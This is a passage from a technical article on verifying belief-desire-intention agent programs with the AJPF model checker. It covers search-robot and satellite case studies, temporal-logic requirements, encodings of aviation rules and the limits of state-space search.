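|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to `leave` | None | `leave` | Find a plan for `leave`; commit to `leave` |
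| `+at(0,0)` | `at(0,0)` | `leave` | `move_to(0,0)`; commit to `leave` |
| `move_to(0,0)`, where it detects nobody | `at(0,0)` | `leave` | Commit to `leave` |
| Commit to `leave` | `at(0,0)` | `leave` | Find a plan for `leave`; commit to `leave` |
| `+empty(0,0)` | `at(0,0)`, `empty(0,0)` | `leave` | `-at(0,0)`; `+at(0,1)`; `move_to(0,1)`; commit to `leave` |
| `-at(0,0)`, `+at(0,1)` and `move_to(0,1)`, in separate cycles; it detects a human | `at(0,1)`, `empty(0,0)` | `leave` | New intention: `+human(0,1)`. Search: commit to `leave` |
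| `+human(0,1)` | `at(0,1)`, `empty(0,0)`, `human(0,1)` | `leave` | Commit to `leave` |
| Commit to `leave`, then `+found` | As above, with `found` | `leave` | New intention: respond to `found`. Search: commit to `leave` |

A separate plan then responds to `found` by sending the survivor's location to a second robot, which lifts the rubble.

The instruction to commit to `leave` stays at the bottom of the stack throughout because `leave` is an achievement goal. The interpreter removes the instruction only when the robot believes that it can leave, and otherwise looks for another plan each time it reaches the bottom. Read literally, the narrower definition of intention has the odd result that the robot intends to leave after the second step in the table but not after the third, when it has finished one plan and not yet selected the next.

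The trace also shows that the robot records its position as (0,1) before it tries to move there. If its wheels jam, it will believe that it is searching a square it never reached. A reviewer can detect this weakness without running the robot, because Gwendolen labels each belief with its source. The label on `at(0,1)` is "self", meaning that the program added the belief, while the label on `human(0,1)` is "percept".

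The order in which the robot handles its intentions also matters. After it detects the human, the new belief waits in a separate intention. By default, the interpreter handles that intention first because it is the most recent. But Gwendolen lets each application replace the rules for selecting intentions and plans. If an application's rule put the search first, the robot would look for its next plan before it believed anyone was there, mark (0,1) as empty and drive away from the survivor. EASS, a variant of the language, avoids this delay by updating beliefs as soon as the percepts arrive.

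### Other agent languages

Other BDI languages, including AgentSpeak, Jason (an extended version of AgentSpeak) and GOAL, differ from Gwendolen in how a program represents the agent's reasons and in which tools can check it. Four of the tools in the table (SPIN, NuSMV, PRISM and Storm) are general-purpose model checkers. PRISM and Storm can also calculate probabilities.

| Language | How it represents the agent's reasons | Tools for model checking |
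|---|---|---|
| Gwendolen | Beliefs, goals, plans and stacks of intended steps | AJPF, which runs the program itself; translations for SPIN and PRISM |
| AgentSpeak and Jason | Much the same, with plans of a similar form | Translation of a restricted version of AgentSpeak for SPIN |
| GOAL | Beliefs, goals and rules for choosing the next action | AJPF; a checker built on GOAL's own interpreter; translation of single-agent programs for Storm or PRISM |
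| vGOAL, an extension of GOAL | Beliefs, an ordered list of goals, rules for actions and messages, and safety requirements | Translations for NuSMV and Storm |

Engineers choosing between these tools often have to trade speed against closeness to the real program. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites a property that took 65 seconds to check in SPIN and nine hours in AJPF. But the SPIN translation describes an abstract version of the agent, while AJPF explores the code that will run. To address this gap for vGOAL, Yang and Holvoet prove that their translation behaves the same way as the original specification. Their method is still slow when the agents have many goals. For three warehouse robots with one delivery each, building one of the models took about 90 seconds and checking it in NuSMV took less than two seconds. With three deliveries each, building the model took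 almost seven hours and checking it took 24 minutes.

If a requirement concerns intentions, what the agent's state contains matters as well as speed. A vGOAL state contains beliefs and goals but no stack of intended steps. The closest thing to an intention is the first goal on the list, which the agent pursues before moving on to the next. Engineers would have to rewrite a rule about intentions as a rule about that goal and the agent's actions.

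### Learned components inside the agent

Writing every belief and plan by hand is laborious, and many researchers now use machine learning for part of the work. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI agents, including systems whose makers did not call them BDI agents but which have parts that correspond to beliefs, goals or plans. Fifty of the papers used language models.

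Learning was concentrated in a few parts of the agent. Of the 98 papers, 81 used it to represent beliefs, to plan, or both. Only three used it for filtering, in which the agent chooses which goals to pursue, and none used it for option generation, in which the agent works out what it could pursue. Agiollo and Omicini think this is probably because these steps need output that someone can verify, which learned models rarely provide. But many of the systems don't have hand-written rules for these steps either, because a learned model goes straight from its input to a plan, and any weighing of options is hidden inside it.

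A learned component interferes least with inspection when it only supplies beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini describe a system by Montagna and colleagues in which a decision tree suggests actions to a Jason agent. The agent receives each suggestion as a belief, then either follows it or relies on rules written by experts. Engineers can verify what the agent does with a suggestion even if the suggestion is bad.

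In other systems, a learned model estimates which of the existing plans is most likely to succeed, and updates its estimates with experience. Engineers can still read every plan, but the agent's choices may change after they have checked the agent. They can allow for this by checking every plan that the model might select in each situation, not just the one it currently ranks highest.

The largest group, 51 papers, uses learning to write new plans. Checking the original plans then reveals little about the finished system, which may act on plans written after the check. Agiollo and Omicini warn that if the agent also represents its intentions as numbers inside a network, nobody can validate what it intends. They expect future work to generate explicit, symbolic intentions that engineers can verify.

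The architecture that Luckcuck and colleagues propose for the nuclear-store rover confines learning to narrow functions such as classifying images. All information goes through a "Central Executive", which contains the BDI agent and a component that explains its decisions. Other components may communicate directly to avoid bottlenecks, but only if the executive receives the same information at the same time. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that it will be difficult to explain the behaviour of any part that operates separately from the executive.

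Luckcuck adds that a learned component should not connect directly to the motors and should be paired with a governor, which stops outputs outside safe limits from reaching the rest of the system. An ordinary software monitor would itself need to be verified, so Luckcuck recommends a governor that enforces a formal specification.

### How decisions escape the agent

Even a system with all the right components can make its important decisions outside the agent program. Dennis and colleagues also wrote a cruise-control agent that accelerates only if it believes `safe`. A separate formula determines whether accelerating is safe, using the positions and speeds of the two cars, their braking power and their reaction time. They assume that the result is correct, which is reasonable because other researchers had proved that the formula prevents collisions. But if a neural network replaced the formula,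 the agent program would stay the same and pass the same check, even though the network would determine when the car could speed up.

A reviewer can look for this problem by listing the beliefs the agent receives and asking how much of the decision each one has already settled. "There is a car 30 metres ahead" leaves the agent to decide what to do, whereas "it is safe to accelerate" leaves it almost nothing to decide. The reviewer can then give the agent the same beliefs while changing the components around it. If the machine takes different risks, those components are making decisions that the check on the agent did not cover.

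The components that carry out an agent's intentions can also make decisions that don't appear in its reasons. When the satellite agent needs to move, the continuous engine calculates a path and names it, and the agent passes the name to the physical engine without examining the path. Dennis and colleagues could therefore use the same placeholder, `plan`, for every path when they checked the agent. This works if all the paths are equally safe. But if one passed dangerously close to another satellite, the continuous engine would in effect decide whether to take that risk, and the agent's intention would look the same either way. A reviewer should be suspicious of any step that contains a detail the agent never uses in a guard.

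It also helps to compare a log of the commands that reach the motors with a log of the steps the agent executed. Some commands will have no matching step, because an autopilot constantly makes small corrections on its own. But if the rover changes its destination or enters a high-radiation area without a matching step, something other than the agent has made a consequential decision.

In the worst case, the agent still stores an intention, but the intention no longer controls its behavior. Suppose engineers give the rover a learned planner that initially chooses only the route to each waypoint. After later updates, the planner also chooses the waypoints, but the agent still records an intention to reach Waypoint C. Any explanation based on that record would be false, even though every entry in the agent's program was readable and had passed its checks. A reviewer can test for this in simulation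 by deleting the goal of reaching Waypoint C. If the rover drives there anyway, the stored intention did not cause it to do so.

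## Writing the requirement as a logical formula

A model checker needs a requirement with an exact meaning. "The rover must not knowingly endanger a drum" does not specify what the rover's program must contain for the rover to count as knowing something, or when the rule applies. The model checker AJPF has requirements written in its own property language, which combines temporal logic with operators that look up an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions.

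### The property language

Dennis and colleagues (2011) define a formula φ by the following grammar, in which a vertical bar separates the alternatives:

φ ::= B f | G f | I f | A f | P(f) | φ ∨ φ | ¬φ | φ U φ | φ R φ

The letter f stands for a single fact without variables, such as `at(0,1)`. In a system with several agents, the operators B, G, I and A also include an agent's name. The symbol ∨ means "or", U means "until" and R means "releases". Engineers can define the other usual symbols from these. For example, φ ⇒ ψ ("if φ then ψ") is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ, and ◊φ is short for "true U φ".

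Five of the operators describe the state of the system at one moment:

| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B f (belief) | f follows from the agent's beliefs, according to its programming language |
| G f (goal) | f is among the agent's goals |
| I f (intention) | f is among the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve f |
| A f (action) | The last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it |
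| P(f) (percept) | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

If the rover has the goal of reaching Waypoint C but has not selected a plan for getting there, G is true and I is false. I is also false for a known side effect or a plain action, since neither is among the agent's goals. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) uses a later version of the language for a simulated taxi. That version has an extra operator, ID, for the intention to take an action.

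The operator B covers beliefs that the agent can infer as well as those it stores. For example, the search robot's program contains a rule that the whole area is empty if the robot knows of no square it hasn't marked as empty. "B area_empty" can therefore be true even though the program never stores "area_empty" as a belief. But B applies only to single facts, so an engineer can't use it for beliefs about the future or about another agent's beliefs. Dennis and colleagues kept B this simple because agent languages don't usually implement a full logic of belief.

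The same restriction affects negation. An agent that doesn't believe it is on its path (¬B on_path) may have no information about its position, whereas an agent that believes it is not on its path (B ¬on_path) has reached a conclusion. The grammar allows only the first, so to express the second, the programmer has to give the agent a separate belief, such as `off_path`.

### From questions to formulas

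The table translates some plain questions about an agent into formulas. Most come from the satellite, search-robot and aircraft studies, some with shortened names.

| Question | Requirement in words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| What is it trying to do? | If the satellite believes it has left its path, it will at some point intend to be on it | □(B ¬on_path ⇒ ◊ I on_path) |
| Why did it act? | The satellite reports that it is holding its position only if it believes that it is | □(A send(maintaining) ⇒ B maintaining) |
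| May it stop? | The search robot believes it can leave only if it believes it has found someone or the area is empty | □(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty)) |
| Will it help? | If the lifting robot believes there is a trapped person, it will at some point intend to free them or believe they are free | □(B human ⇒ ◊(I free ∨ B free)) |
| Does it know when to give up? | Once the aircraft's agent believes the mission is complete, it will eventually drop the mission for good | □(B complete ⇒ ◊□(¬G mission ∧ ¬I mission)) |

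*Verifying autonomous systems* gives the first formula, but as printed it breaks the grammar because ¬on_path is not a single fact. An engineer would enter `off_path` instead. The ◊ is necessary because the satellite needs time to select a plan. Its intention may also lapse between plans, as the search robot's did, so a formula that required the intention at every moment would fail even when the satellite was behaving correctly. The lifting robot's formula includes the alternative "B free" to cover a person who gets free before the robot has formed any intention. The satellite formula has no such alternative, so a satellite that drifted back onto its path before selecting a plan could violate it.

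The second formula shows that the satellite held the belief whenever it had just sent the report, but not that the belief prompted the report. To check that, an engineer has to read the guard of the plan that sends the report. The formula is also slightly stricter than its description in words. "A send(maintaining)" stays true until another action changes the environment, so the satellite has to keep the belief until then. If the satellite noticed a drift immediately after sending an accurate report, the formula would fail.

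The third formula restricts when the robot may leave but does not require it to leave, so a robot that searched forever would satisfy it. Engineers who also want the robot to finish need another formula, such as □(B found ⇒ ◊B can_leave).

In the last formula, the part about intention is redundant if both operators refer to the same goal. An agent can intend only what it has as a goal, so ¬G mission already implies ¬I mission.

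### Three Rules of the Air

The requirements in the table were written by people who knew the programs. It is harder to translate rules that someone else wrote for human pilots. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, started with the British Rules of the Air, a document of around 15,000 words. They set aside rules that mention specific heights and distances, and rules that depend on notions such as likelihood or another pilot's expectations. They then translated three of the remaining rules:

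| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right | □(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)) |
| Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise | □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right)) |
| An aircraft must not taxi without permission | □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven) |

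The first formula checks that the agent believes it is heading right, not that the aircraft has turned. In this program, when the agent handles an approaching object, its plan deletes the old direction and adds `direction(right)` itself, without a compass reading. If the rudder jammed, the aircraft would keep flying straight and the formula would still hold.

The formula's condition has a similar weakness. The plan that adds `direction(right)` also adds the belief `objectIsApproaching` a few steps later. If no other plan adds that belief, an agent that ignored the sensor's warning would never acquire it, and would satisfy the formula by doing nothing. A formula that began with the sensor's message would catch this failure. The existing formula does catch other failures. When Webster and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault that made the agent turn right to avoid the object and then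 left to follow its route, AJPF reported that the agent had violated the rule.

The second formula is looser than the rule because it bans right turns near an aerodrome but doesn't require left turns. It also groups traffic patterns, ground signals and instructions from a controller under the single belief `toldOtherwise`. The English version in the 2013 article applies when the agent "believes it has not been told to do otherwise", but the formula applies whenever the agent doesn't believe it has been told. An agent with no information either way may turn right under the English version but not under the formula.

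The first two rules can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to change heading near an aerodrome and meets another aircraft head-on, one rule requires a right turn and the other forbids it. Webster and colleagues first checked a simpler program with the model checker SPIN, using an aerodrome rule that had an exception for approaching objects. The AJPF version of the rule has no exception, yet the agent satisfied both formulas, so it never holds all the conflicting beliefs at once. The order of priority therefore comes from how the program updates its beliefs, which the requirements don't show.

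A literal translation can also be too strict. If the approaching aircraft starts to roll to its left, a competent pilot will turn left too, since turning right would make a collision more likely. When Webster and colleagues added plans for this situation, the agent no longer satisfied the original head-on formula. They replaced it with separate formulas for when the approaching aircraft intends to turn right, when it intends to turn left, and when its intention is unknown.

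In Webster, Cameron and colleagues, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, the head-on rule becomes

□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◊B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

The same formula covers the commander's duty to avoid collisions and the ban on flying dangerously close to other aircraft, but it no longer includes the right turn. Webster and colleagues explain that once the agent selects the emergency phase, the route planner will calculate a path to the right, and they assume that the planner and the flight controls work. Anyone who relies on this proof for the right-turn rule therefore needs separate evidence about the planner. The permission rule, by contrast, now takes three formulas, because the aircraft needs clearance to taxi, to line up on the runway and to take off.

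### Encoding the rule against knowing harm

The principle that an agent must never intend something it believes will lead to harm is harder to enter than any of these rules. In its corrected form it reads

□(B□(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ)

This breaks the grammar twice, because it places a statement about the future inside B and because φ stands for anything the agent might intend, while the language cannot refer to every possible goal. Even the simpler □B¬bad breaks the grammar, because ¬bad is not a single fact. The nearest formula that AJPF accepts is the weaker □¬B bad.

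Engineers can get around the restriction by having the program draw the conclusion about harm and store it as a belief. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, did this for a "consequence engine", a component that simulates each action open to a robot and filters out the ethically worse ones. The engine originally had no beliefs for AJPF to inspect. They extended it to store its predictions and its selected actions as beliefs, and then proved the following formula for four actions, a₁ to a₄:

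□((B sel(a₁) ∧ B outcome(a₁, human(hole))) ⇒ (B outcome(a₂, human(hole)) ∧ B outcome(a₃, human(hole)) ∧ B outcome(a₄, human(hole))))

In words, if the engine selects a₁ while predicting that a person will fall into a hole, it predicts the same result for every other action. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield note that they could instead have given AJPF a richer property language, but it was not yet clear what such a language should include.

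The same method works for the rover. Suppose it can reach Waypoint C either through a gap between two drums or along an aisle. The programmer makes each route a possible goal, `follow(gap)` or `follow(aisle)`, and writes a rule that a route is unsafe if a drum leaves too little room to pass. The principle then becomes two formulas:

□(B unsafe(gap) ⇒ ¬I follow(gap))

□(B unsafe(aisle) ⇒ ¬I follow(aisle))

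If the rover can select the gap while it believes that the gap is unsafe, AJPF will return the run in which this happens.

The formulas no longer mention harm or the future, and `unsafe` means whatever the programmer's rule makes it mean. Without that rule, the rover could believe that a drum was in the gap and that the gap was too narrow, never conclude that the route was unsafe, and drive in without violating the formulas. The programmer also has to treat each route as a goal, since I is always false for a plain action, and give each route its own name. With the satellite's shared placeholder, a belief `unsafe(plan)` could not distinguish a dangerous path from a safe one.

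An engineer can check part of the programmer's work with the percept operator. For example,

□(P(blocked(gap)) ⇒ ◊B unsafe(gap))

requires the rover to conclude that the gap is unsafe whenever its sensors could tell it that a drum blocks the way. This is a fair test only if the percept lasts long enough for the rover to read it. It also leaves open whether the sensors would detect a real drum.

Timing is another difficulty. If the rover learns about the drum while already driving through the gap, it will believe that the route is unsafe but still intend to follow it until it drops the goal. AJPF normally checks a requirement at the end of each reasoning cycle, and Gwendolen executes one step per cycle, so the check may fall between the discovery and the response. The formula would then fail even though the rover reacted as quickly as it could. Replacing ¬I follow(gap) with ◊¬I follow(gap)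 removes the false alarm but allows any finite delay, during which the rover could hit the drum. The engineer has to decide how long a response may take and include that limit in the requirement.

### Errors that a successful check can hide

If a requirement is too strict, AJPF returns a counterexample that an engineer can use to see what went wrong. The check succeeds when a requirement is too weak, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

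An "if" formula can pass a check without testing anything, because it is true whenever its condition never arises. The search robot learns about a survivor only through its sensors. Dennis and colleagues (2018) point out that without simulated percepts, a check would cover only the robot's behaviour when it sees nobody. Every formula beginning "if the robot sees a human" would then be true, whatever the robot's plans did. Mismatched names have the same effect. Their formula for the search robot uses the belief `can_leave`, but the part of the program they print records the belief as `leave`. An engineer who copied the formula without matching the names could get a successful check that tested nothing.

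To detect this, the engineer can ask AJPF to prove that the condition never occurs, in this case □¬B can_leave. If the proof succeeds, the original result is worthless. If it fails, the counterexample is a run in which the condition occurs, and the engineer can check whether the situation is realistic.

A wrong operator is harder to see. Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that the leader of a group of satellites never believes it has given one satellite two positions at once. Their formula is

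□B position(ag1, left) ⇒ ¬(B position(ag1, middle) ∧ B position(ag1, right))

If the leader has assigned the satellite to both left and middle but not right, the part in brackets is false, so the formula is true. The formula therefore rules out all three positions together but allows two. Replacing ∧ with ∨ corrects this, and the paper's next formula, about two satellites in the same position, does use ∨.

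Misplaced brackets can also change what a formula requires. Without a pair around the whole implication, □ covers only the condition, so the formula applies only if the leader believes at every moment that the satellite is on the left. Dennis and colleagues print two versions of a requirement for the search robot. In the first, the robot must visit every square if it never sees a human. In the second, □ covers the whole statement, so whenever the robot doesn't currently see a human, it must go on to visit every square. A robot that finds the survivor on its second square and stops satisfies the first version but violates the second. Since they report that the check succeeded, the brackets in the second version are probably a misprint.

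The order of the two sides of a formula can matter. Webster and colleagues read "p R q" as requiring q to hold until p does, which is the usual convention. Dennis and colleagues print the definition with the two sides reversed. "B complete R G mission" would normally require an agent to keep its goal until it believes the mission is complete. Under the reversed definition, it would have to believe from the start that the mission was complete.

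A good way to find such mistakes is to write a few short runs, decide in advance which ones the requirement should reject, and test the formula on them. Engineers can also plant a fault in the program, as Webster and colleagues did. A leader programmed to assign one satellite to both left and middle would have exposed the misplaced ∧. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating formulas back into ordinary language, so that people not trained in logic can compare them with what they asked for.

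Statements about "all" squares or "any" satellite bring a different risk, because the grammar has no symbol for "all". The engineer has to write out every case. For the 3 × 3 grid, "the robot will visit every square" becomes

◊B at(0,0) ∧ ◊B at(0,1) ∧ ◊B at(0,2) ∧ ◊B at(1,0) ∧ ◊B at(1,1) ∧ ◊B at(1,2) ∧ ◊B at(2,0) ∧ ◊B at(2,1) ∧ ◊B at(2,2)

A 10 × 10 grid would need a hundred such parts, and a proof for one grid doesn't carry over to a larger one. The number of cases grows faster when a requirement compares things with each other. Four satellites form six pairs, so a rule that no two of them share any of three positions has 18 cases. The formula that Dennis and colleagues print covers three of these, comparing one satellite with each of the others in the left position. Generating the cases with a script from the program's own list of names, and checking that there are as many as expected,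 is safer than typing them by hand.

Testing the existing formulas will not reveal a requirement that has no formula. One safeguard is to keep a record of which formula covers which requirement. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) includes a table that matches the terms in the agent's contract (a statement of what the component guarantees) with their counterparts in AJPF's language. A gap in such a table reveals a contract requirement that someone forgot to translate, but not a requirement that is missing from the contract too.

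Some requirements aren't in the written rules, so engineers have to ask people who know the work. Webster and colleagues interviewed aviation experts and derived 15 further requirements that the Rules of the Air don't spell out. One is that the agent must keep checking its fuel, written □◊B polled(fuel). Another is that it must know its fuel level before it starts to taxi, and a third is that it must stop pursuing a completed mission. Webster and colleagues remark that this last requirement seems almost too obvious to state for a human commander, but that engineers have to list it for an autonomous system.

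## Checking every run of the agent program

Once the requirement is written as a formula, AJPF can check it against every run of the agent program. A run is one complete sequence of states the program could go through. Runs differ mainly because the agent can receive different information, so engineers first have to describe everything it might receive from outside.

### Modelling what reaches the agent

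Dennis and colleagues compiled this description for their satellites by reading code. They found the four kinds of belief that the abstraction engine can pass on in its program, then worked out which values each could take. Messages come directly from other agents, so the researchers searched those agents' programs for the instruction `send`. The leader, a separate program that assigns positions to four satellites, has no sensors and gets all its information from messages.

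They did this by hand, and suggest automating it so that nobody overlooks an input. Their list leaves out messages from unknown agents and messages corrupted in transit, so the results don't cover an attacker who sends the leader false reports.

The next step is to write an environment model, a short Java program that replaces the sensors, the control system and the outside world. Whenever the agent acts, this program picks new percepts and messages at random. A random choice normally has one result, but during model checking AJPF follows every possible result as a separate branch. For example, if the satellite switches a thruster to its other fuel line, AJPF explores runs in which the thruster works again and runs in which it stays broken.

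The environment model includes situations that may be physically impossible. For the cruise-control agent, Dennis and colleagues included the case in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time, noting that a faulty sensor might report this. A requirement that holds with such inputs also holds without them, but if a requirement fails, it may fail only in a situation that never arises.

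The check covers every run that the environment model allows, but the model also leaves out some runs that could happen. To limit the number of runs, Dennis and colleagues assume that the agent reasons instantaneously and that only its actions take time, so percepts change only when the agent acts. The check therefore skips runs in which new information arrives between two actions, such as one in which a rover learns about a drum after choosing a route but before setting off.

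### The search for a violation

AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. PathFinder has its own virtual machine (the software that executes a Java program), which can save the program's state at a branching point and return to it later. The interpreters for Gwendolen and the other supported languages are written in Java, so AJPF can run the agent's real code in this virtual machine.

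The rover's choice between the gap and the aisle on its way to Waypoint C shows how the search works. Suppose that the rover has one yes-or-no percept for each route, for whether a drum blocks it, and that the programmer writes two plans. If the rover doesn't believe that the aisle is unsafe, it follows the aisle, and otherwise it follows the gap. The programmer has forgotten to make the rover check the gap. The requirement is

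□(B unsafe(gap) ⇒ ¬I follow(gap))

Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, describe how AJPF searches for a violation:

1. It negates the requirement. For the rover, the result is ◊(B unsafe(gap) ∧ I follow(gap)), which describes the runs that break the rule.
2. It translates the negated formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run one state at a time and recognises the runs that fit the formula. The rover's automaton needs only two states, "no violation yet" and "violation".
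3. It runs the agent for one reasoning cycle, looks up the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, and updates the automaton.
4. It repeats step 3 until it finds a violation, rules one out for this branch, or reaches a combination of program state and automaton state that it has seen before. Unless it has found a violation, it then returns to the last branching point with an untried option.
5. If it finds a violation, it stops and reports the steps that led there. If it runs out of untried options, the requirement holds in every run.

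The rover's two percepts have four combinations:

| Drum in the gap | Drum in the aisle | Route the rover chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Aisle | No violation |
| Yes | No | Aisle | No violation |
| No | Yes | Gap | No violation |
| Yes | Yes | Gap | Violation |

A tester who tried one drum at a time would miss the mistake. AJPF would return a run in which the rover receives both percepts, concludes that both routes are unsafe, takes on the goal of following the gap, and selects a plan to do so. An engineer can trace this run backwards to the step where the rover took on the goal, look up the plan responsible, and see that its guard doesn't mention the gap.

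After correcting the guard, the engineer has to run AJPF again, because it stopped at the first violation and there may be others. If drums block both routes, the corrected rover has no matching plan and stays where it is. Staying there satisfies this requirement but would violate a requirement that the rover eventually reach Waypoint C.

A counterexample can come from a mistake in the program, a requirement that is too strict, or percepts that could never occur together. In the last case, the engineer can add an assumption that excludes the combination.

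AJPF can check requirements that contain "eventually" without following a run forever, because the program has only finitely many states and an endless run must at some point return to a combination it has already been in. For example, a requirement might say that if a satellite believes it has left its path, it eventually intends to return. The automaton keeps track of whether such an intention is still due. If the run comes back to an earlier combination and the intention was due the whole time, the satellite could repeat this loop forever without ever intending to return, so AJPF reports a violation. With a requirement such as ◊B found, AJPF can abandon a branch as soon as the robot believes it has found someone, since nothing that happens later could break the requirement.

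Some of the automaton's states are "accepting", and the standard test for a violation is whether a loop passes through at least one of them. Bordini and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which every state in the loop must be accepting. Taken literally, this test would miss an aircraft that kept dropping a completed mission and taking it up again, because the automaton would leave its accepting state each time the agent dropped the mission. Their description may just be loosely worded.

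The search also depends on recognising repeated states. If the program contained a step counter, every state would look new, so programmers mark such data for AJPF to ignore. AJPF also saves time by storing states only at the end of a reasoning cycle. Bordini and colleagues tested these and other optimisations on an agent that has to pick up an object. Ordinary PathFinder visited 11,080 states in just over seven minutes, while AJPF visited 11 states in four seconds. However, AJPF misses any belief that the agent adds and removes within a single cycle, so requirements must not depend on such beliefs.

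### Growth in the number of states

If an agent can receive n independent yes-or-no percepts, there are 2ⁿ combinations of them, and AJPF must follow a branch for each combination every time the agent acts. Ten percepts give 1,024 branches, and twenty give more than a million. The branches multiply with each action, so an agent with ten percepts has 1,024⁵ possible paths after five actions, or about 10¹⁵.

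Many of these paths lead to the same states, so recognising repeated states saves a great deal of work. Even so, each extra percept can double the work, a problem known as state explosion. If the work doubles with each percept, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more percepts.

The satellite's four kinds of belief can take 31 specific forms: eight for being close to a position, eight for having a path to one, three for broken thrusters and twelve for fuel-line settings. If each could be present or absent independently, every action would have more than two billion (2³¹) branches. Dennis and colleagues therefore supplied only a few of these beliefs in each experiment and listed which ones.

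Adding agents has a similar effect, partly because AJPF has to check the different orders in which they might act. Dennis and colleagues (2011) added agents one by one to auction and task-sharing programs, and the number of states grew exponentially. The number of states also depends on the requirement being checked. For one task-sharing program with a single task, it ranged from 79 to 294 depending on the formula.

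Engineers can reduce the problem by checking each agent separately. Dennis and colleagues did this for the robot that searches for a survivor and the robot that lifts the rubble. Checking one requirement for both robots together involved 254 states and took 78 seconds. Checking a matching requirement for each robot alone involved 52 and 28 states and took 25 seconds in total. They then combined the two results by logical deduction, adding the assumption that messages between the robots arrive.

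The time a check takes also depends on how long the agent needs to compute each state. When Dennis and colleagues enlarged the search robot's grid from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6, the number of states rose only from 52 to 187, five for each extra square, but the time rose from 31 seconds to 14 minutes. They attribute the slowdown to the Gwendolen interpreter, which took a long time to work out which squares the robot had not yet checked.

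AJPF also processes each state slowly. In the nine-hour check that Yang and Holvoet cite, of two robots that collect and burn garbage, AJPF covered 23,655 states, or fewer than one per second. SPIN covered 333,413 states in 65 seconds, or more than 5,000 per second. AJPF executes many Java instructions in a slow virtual machine for every step the agent takes.

### The satellite study

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to working satellite software whose programmers had not planned for verification. They had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused hardware faults at chosen moments, and on physical test satellites, which they pushed off course.

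In the simplest experiments, a single satellite has to take up the middle position in a line. The obvious requirement is that it eventually believes it is holding that position, or ◊B maintaining. But this fails at once, because the environment model allows runs in which the satellite asks for a path and never receives one. Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote their assumptions about the rest of the system as formulas, shown here with simplified names:

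| Assumption | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Planning succeeds | □(A request_path ⇒ ◊B have_path) | If the agent requests a path, it eventually believes it has one |
| Plan execution succeeds | □(A follow_path ⇒ ◊B in_position) | If the agent orders the satellite to follow the path, it eventually believes it has arrived |
| Changing the fuel line succeeds | □(A change_line(x) ⇒ ◊¬B broken(x)) | If the agent switches thruster x to its other fuel line, it eventually stops believing that x is broken |
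| No irreparable breaks | □(B broken(x) ⇒ □¬B aborted) | Once the agent believes that x is broken, it never believes it has aborted because of a thruster failure |

The requirement without faults then becomes

(planning succeeds ∧ plan execution succeeds) ⇒ ◊B maintaining

AJPF still explores runs in which planning fails, but these can't violate the formula because its condition is false in those runs. Without the planning assumption, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the satellite either gets into position or never believes it has a path. Showing that the assumptions hold for real hardware is a separate task, and Dennis's later paper *Verifying autonomous systems* discusses doing this by monitoring the system as it runs.

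The experiments ran on a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory. The table gives the preprint's results and the number of percept combinations that the listed inputs allow at each action.

| Possible faults | Combinations | Assumptions | What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Planning and plan execution succeed | The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
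| Thruster x breaks but is repairable | 16 | All four | The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of the three thrusters breaks | 256 | Planning and plan execution succeed | The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The check with three thrusters took by far the longest but proved the least, because a satellite that detected a broken thruster and did nothing about it would satisfy the requirement it tested.

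The result for the repairable thruster has a less obvious weakness: the assumption that there are no irreparable breaks depends partly on the agent's own program, which determines when it aborts. If a faulty program aborted every time thruster x broke, those runs would violate the assumption and so count as successes under the formula. To catch this fault, engineers would need another requirement, such as that the agent never aborts while it believes the thruster is repairable.

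The model checking exposed faults in the agent program that simulation and physical testing had missed. They occurred when information changed very quickly. In one case, the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre when it received information that a thruster had just broken. In another, it had repaired a thruster and then received a report that the same thruster was broken again. Dennis and colleagues added several plans to handle these situations. The gremlin could cause a thruster fault only at moments someone had thought to specify, whereas AJPF tried one after every action.

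Some cases were too large to check. Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that the satellite could recover whichever thruster broke. This required assumptions about repairs to all three thrusters, and AJPF could not build the resulting automaton in a reasonable time. They let only thruster x break instead, so the result doesn't apply if y or z fails.

The experiments with several satellites included no thruster failures. Even so, AJPF took 18 minutes to show that the leader eventually believes its four satellites have formed a line, assuming that they all respond. It took over an hour to show that whenever the leader believes the satellites have formed a square, it eventually believes they have formed a line.

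Some of these figures changed between the 2013 preprint, whose current copy carries a 2018 date, and the journal article that Dennis and colleagues published in 2016:

| Experiment | Preprint | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 33 states, 10 s | 33 states, 12 s |
| One repairable thruster | 2,890 states, 7 min 19 s | 2,754 states, 9 min 4 s |
| Three breakable thrusters | 16,609 states, 1 h 18 min 42 s | 16,609 states, 1 h 18 min 42 s |
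| Leader never gives two satellites the same position | 1,563 states, 10 min 53 s | 2,751 states, 26 min 47 s |

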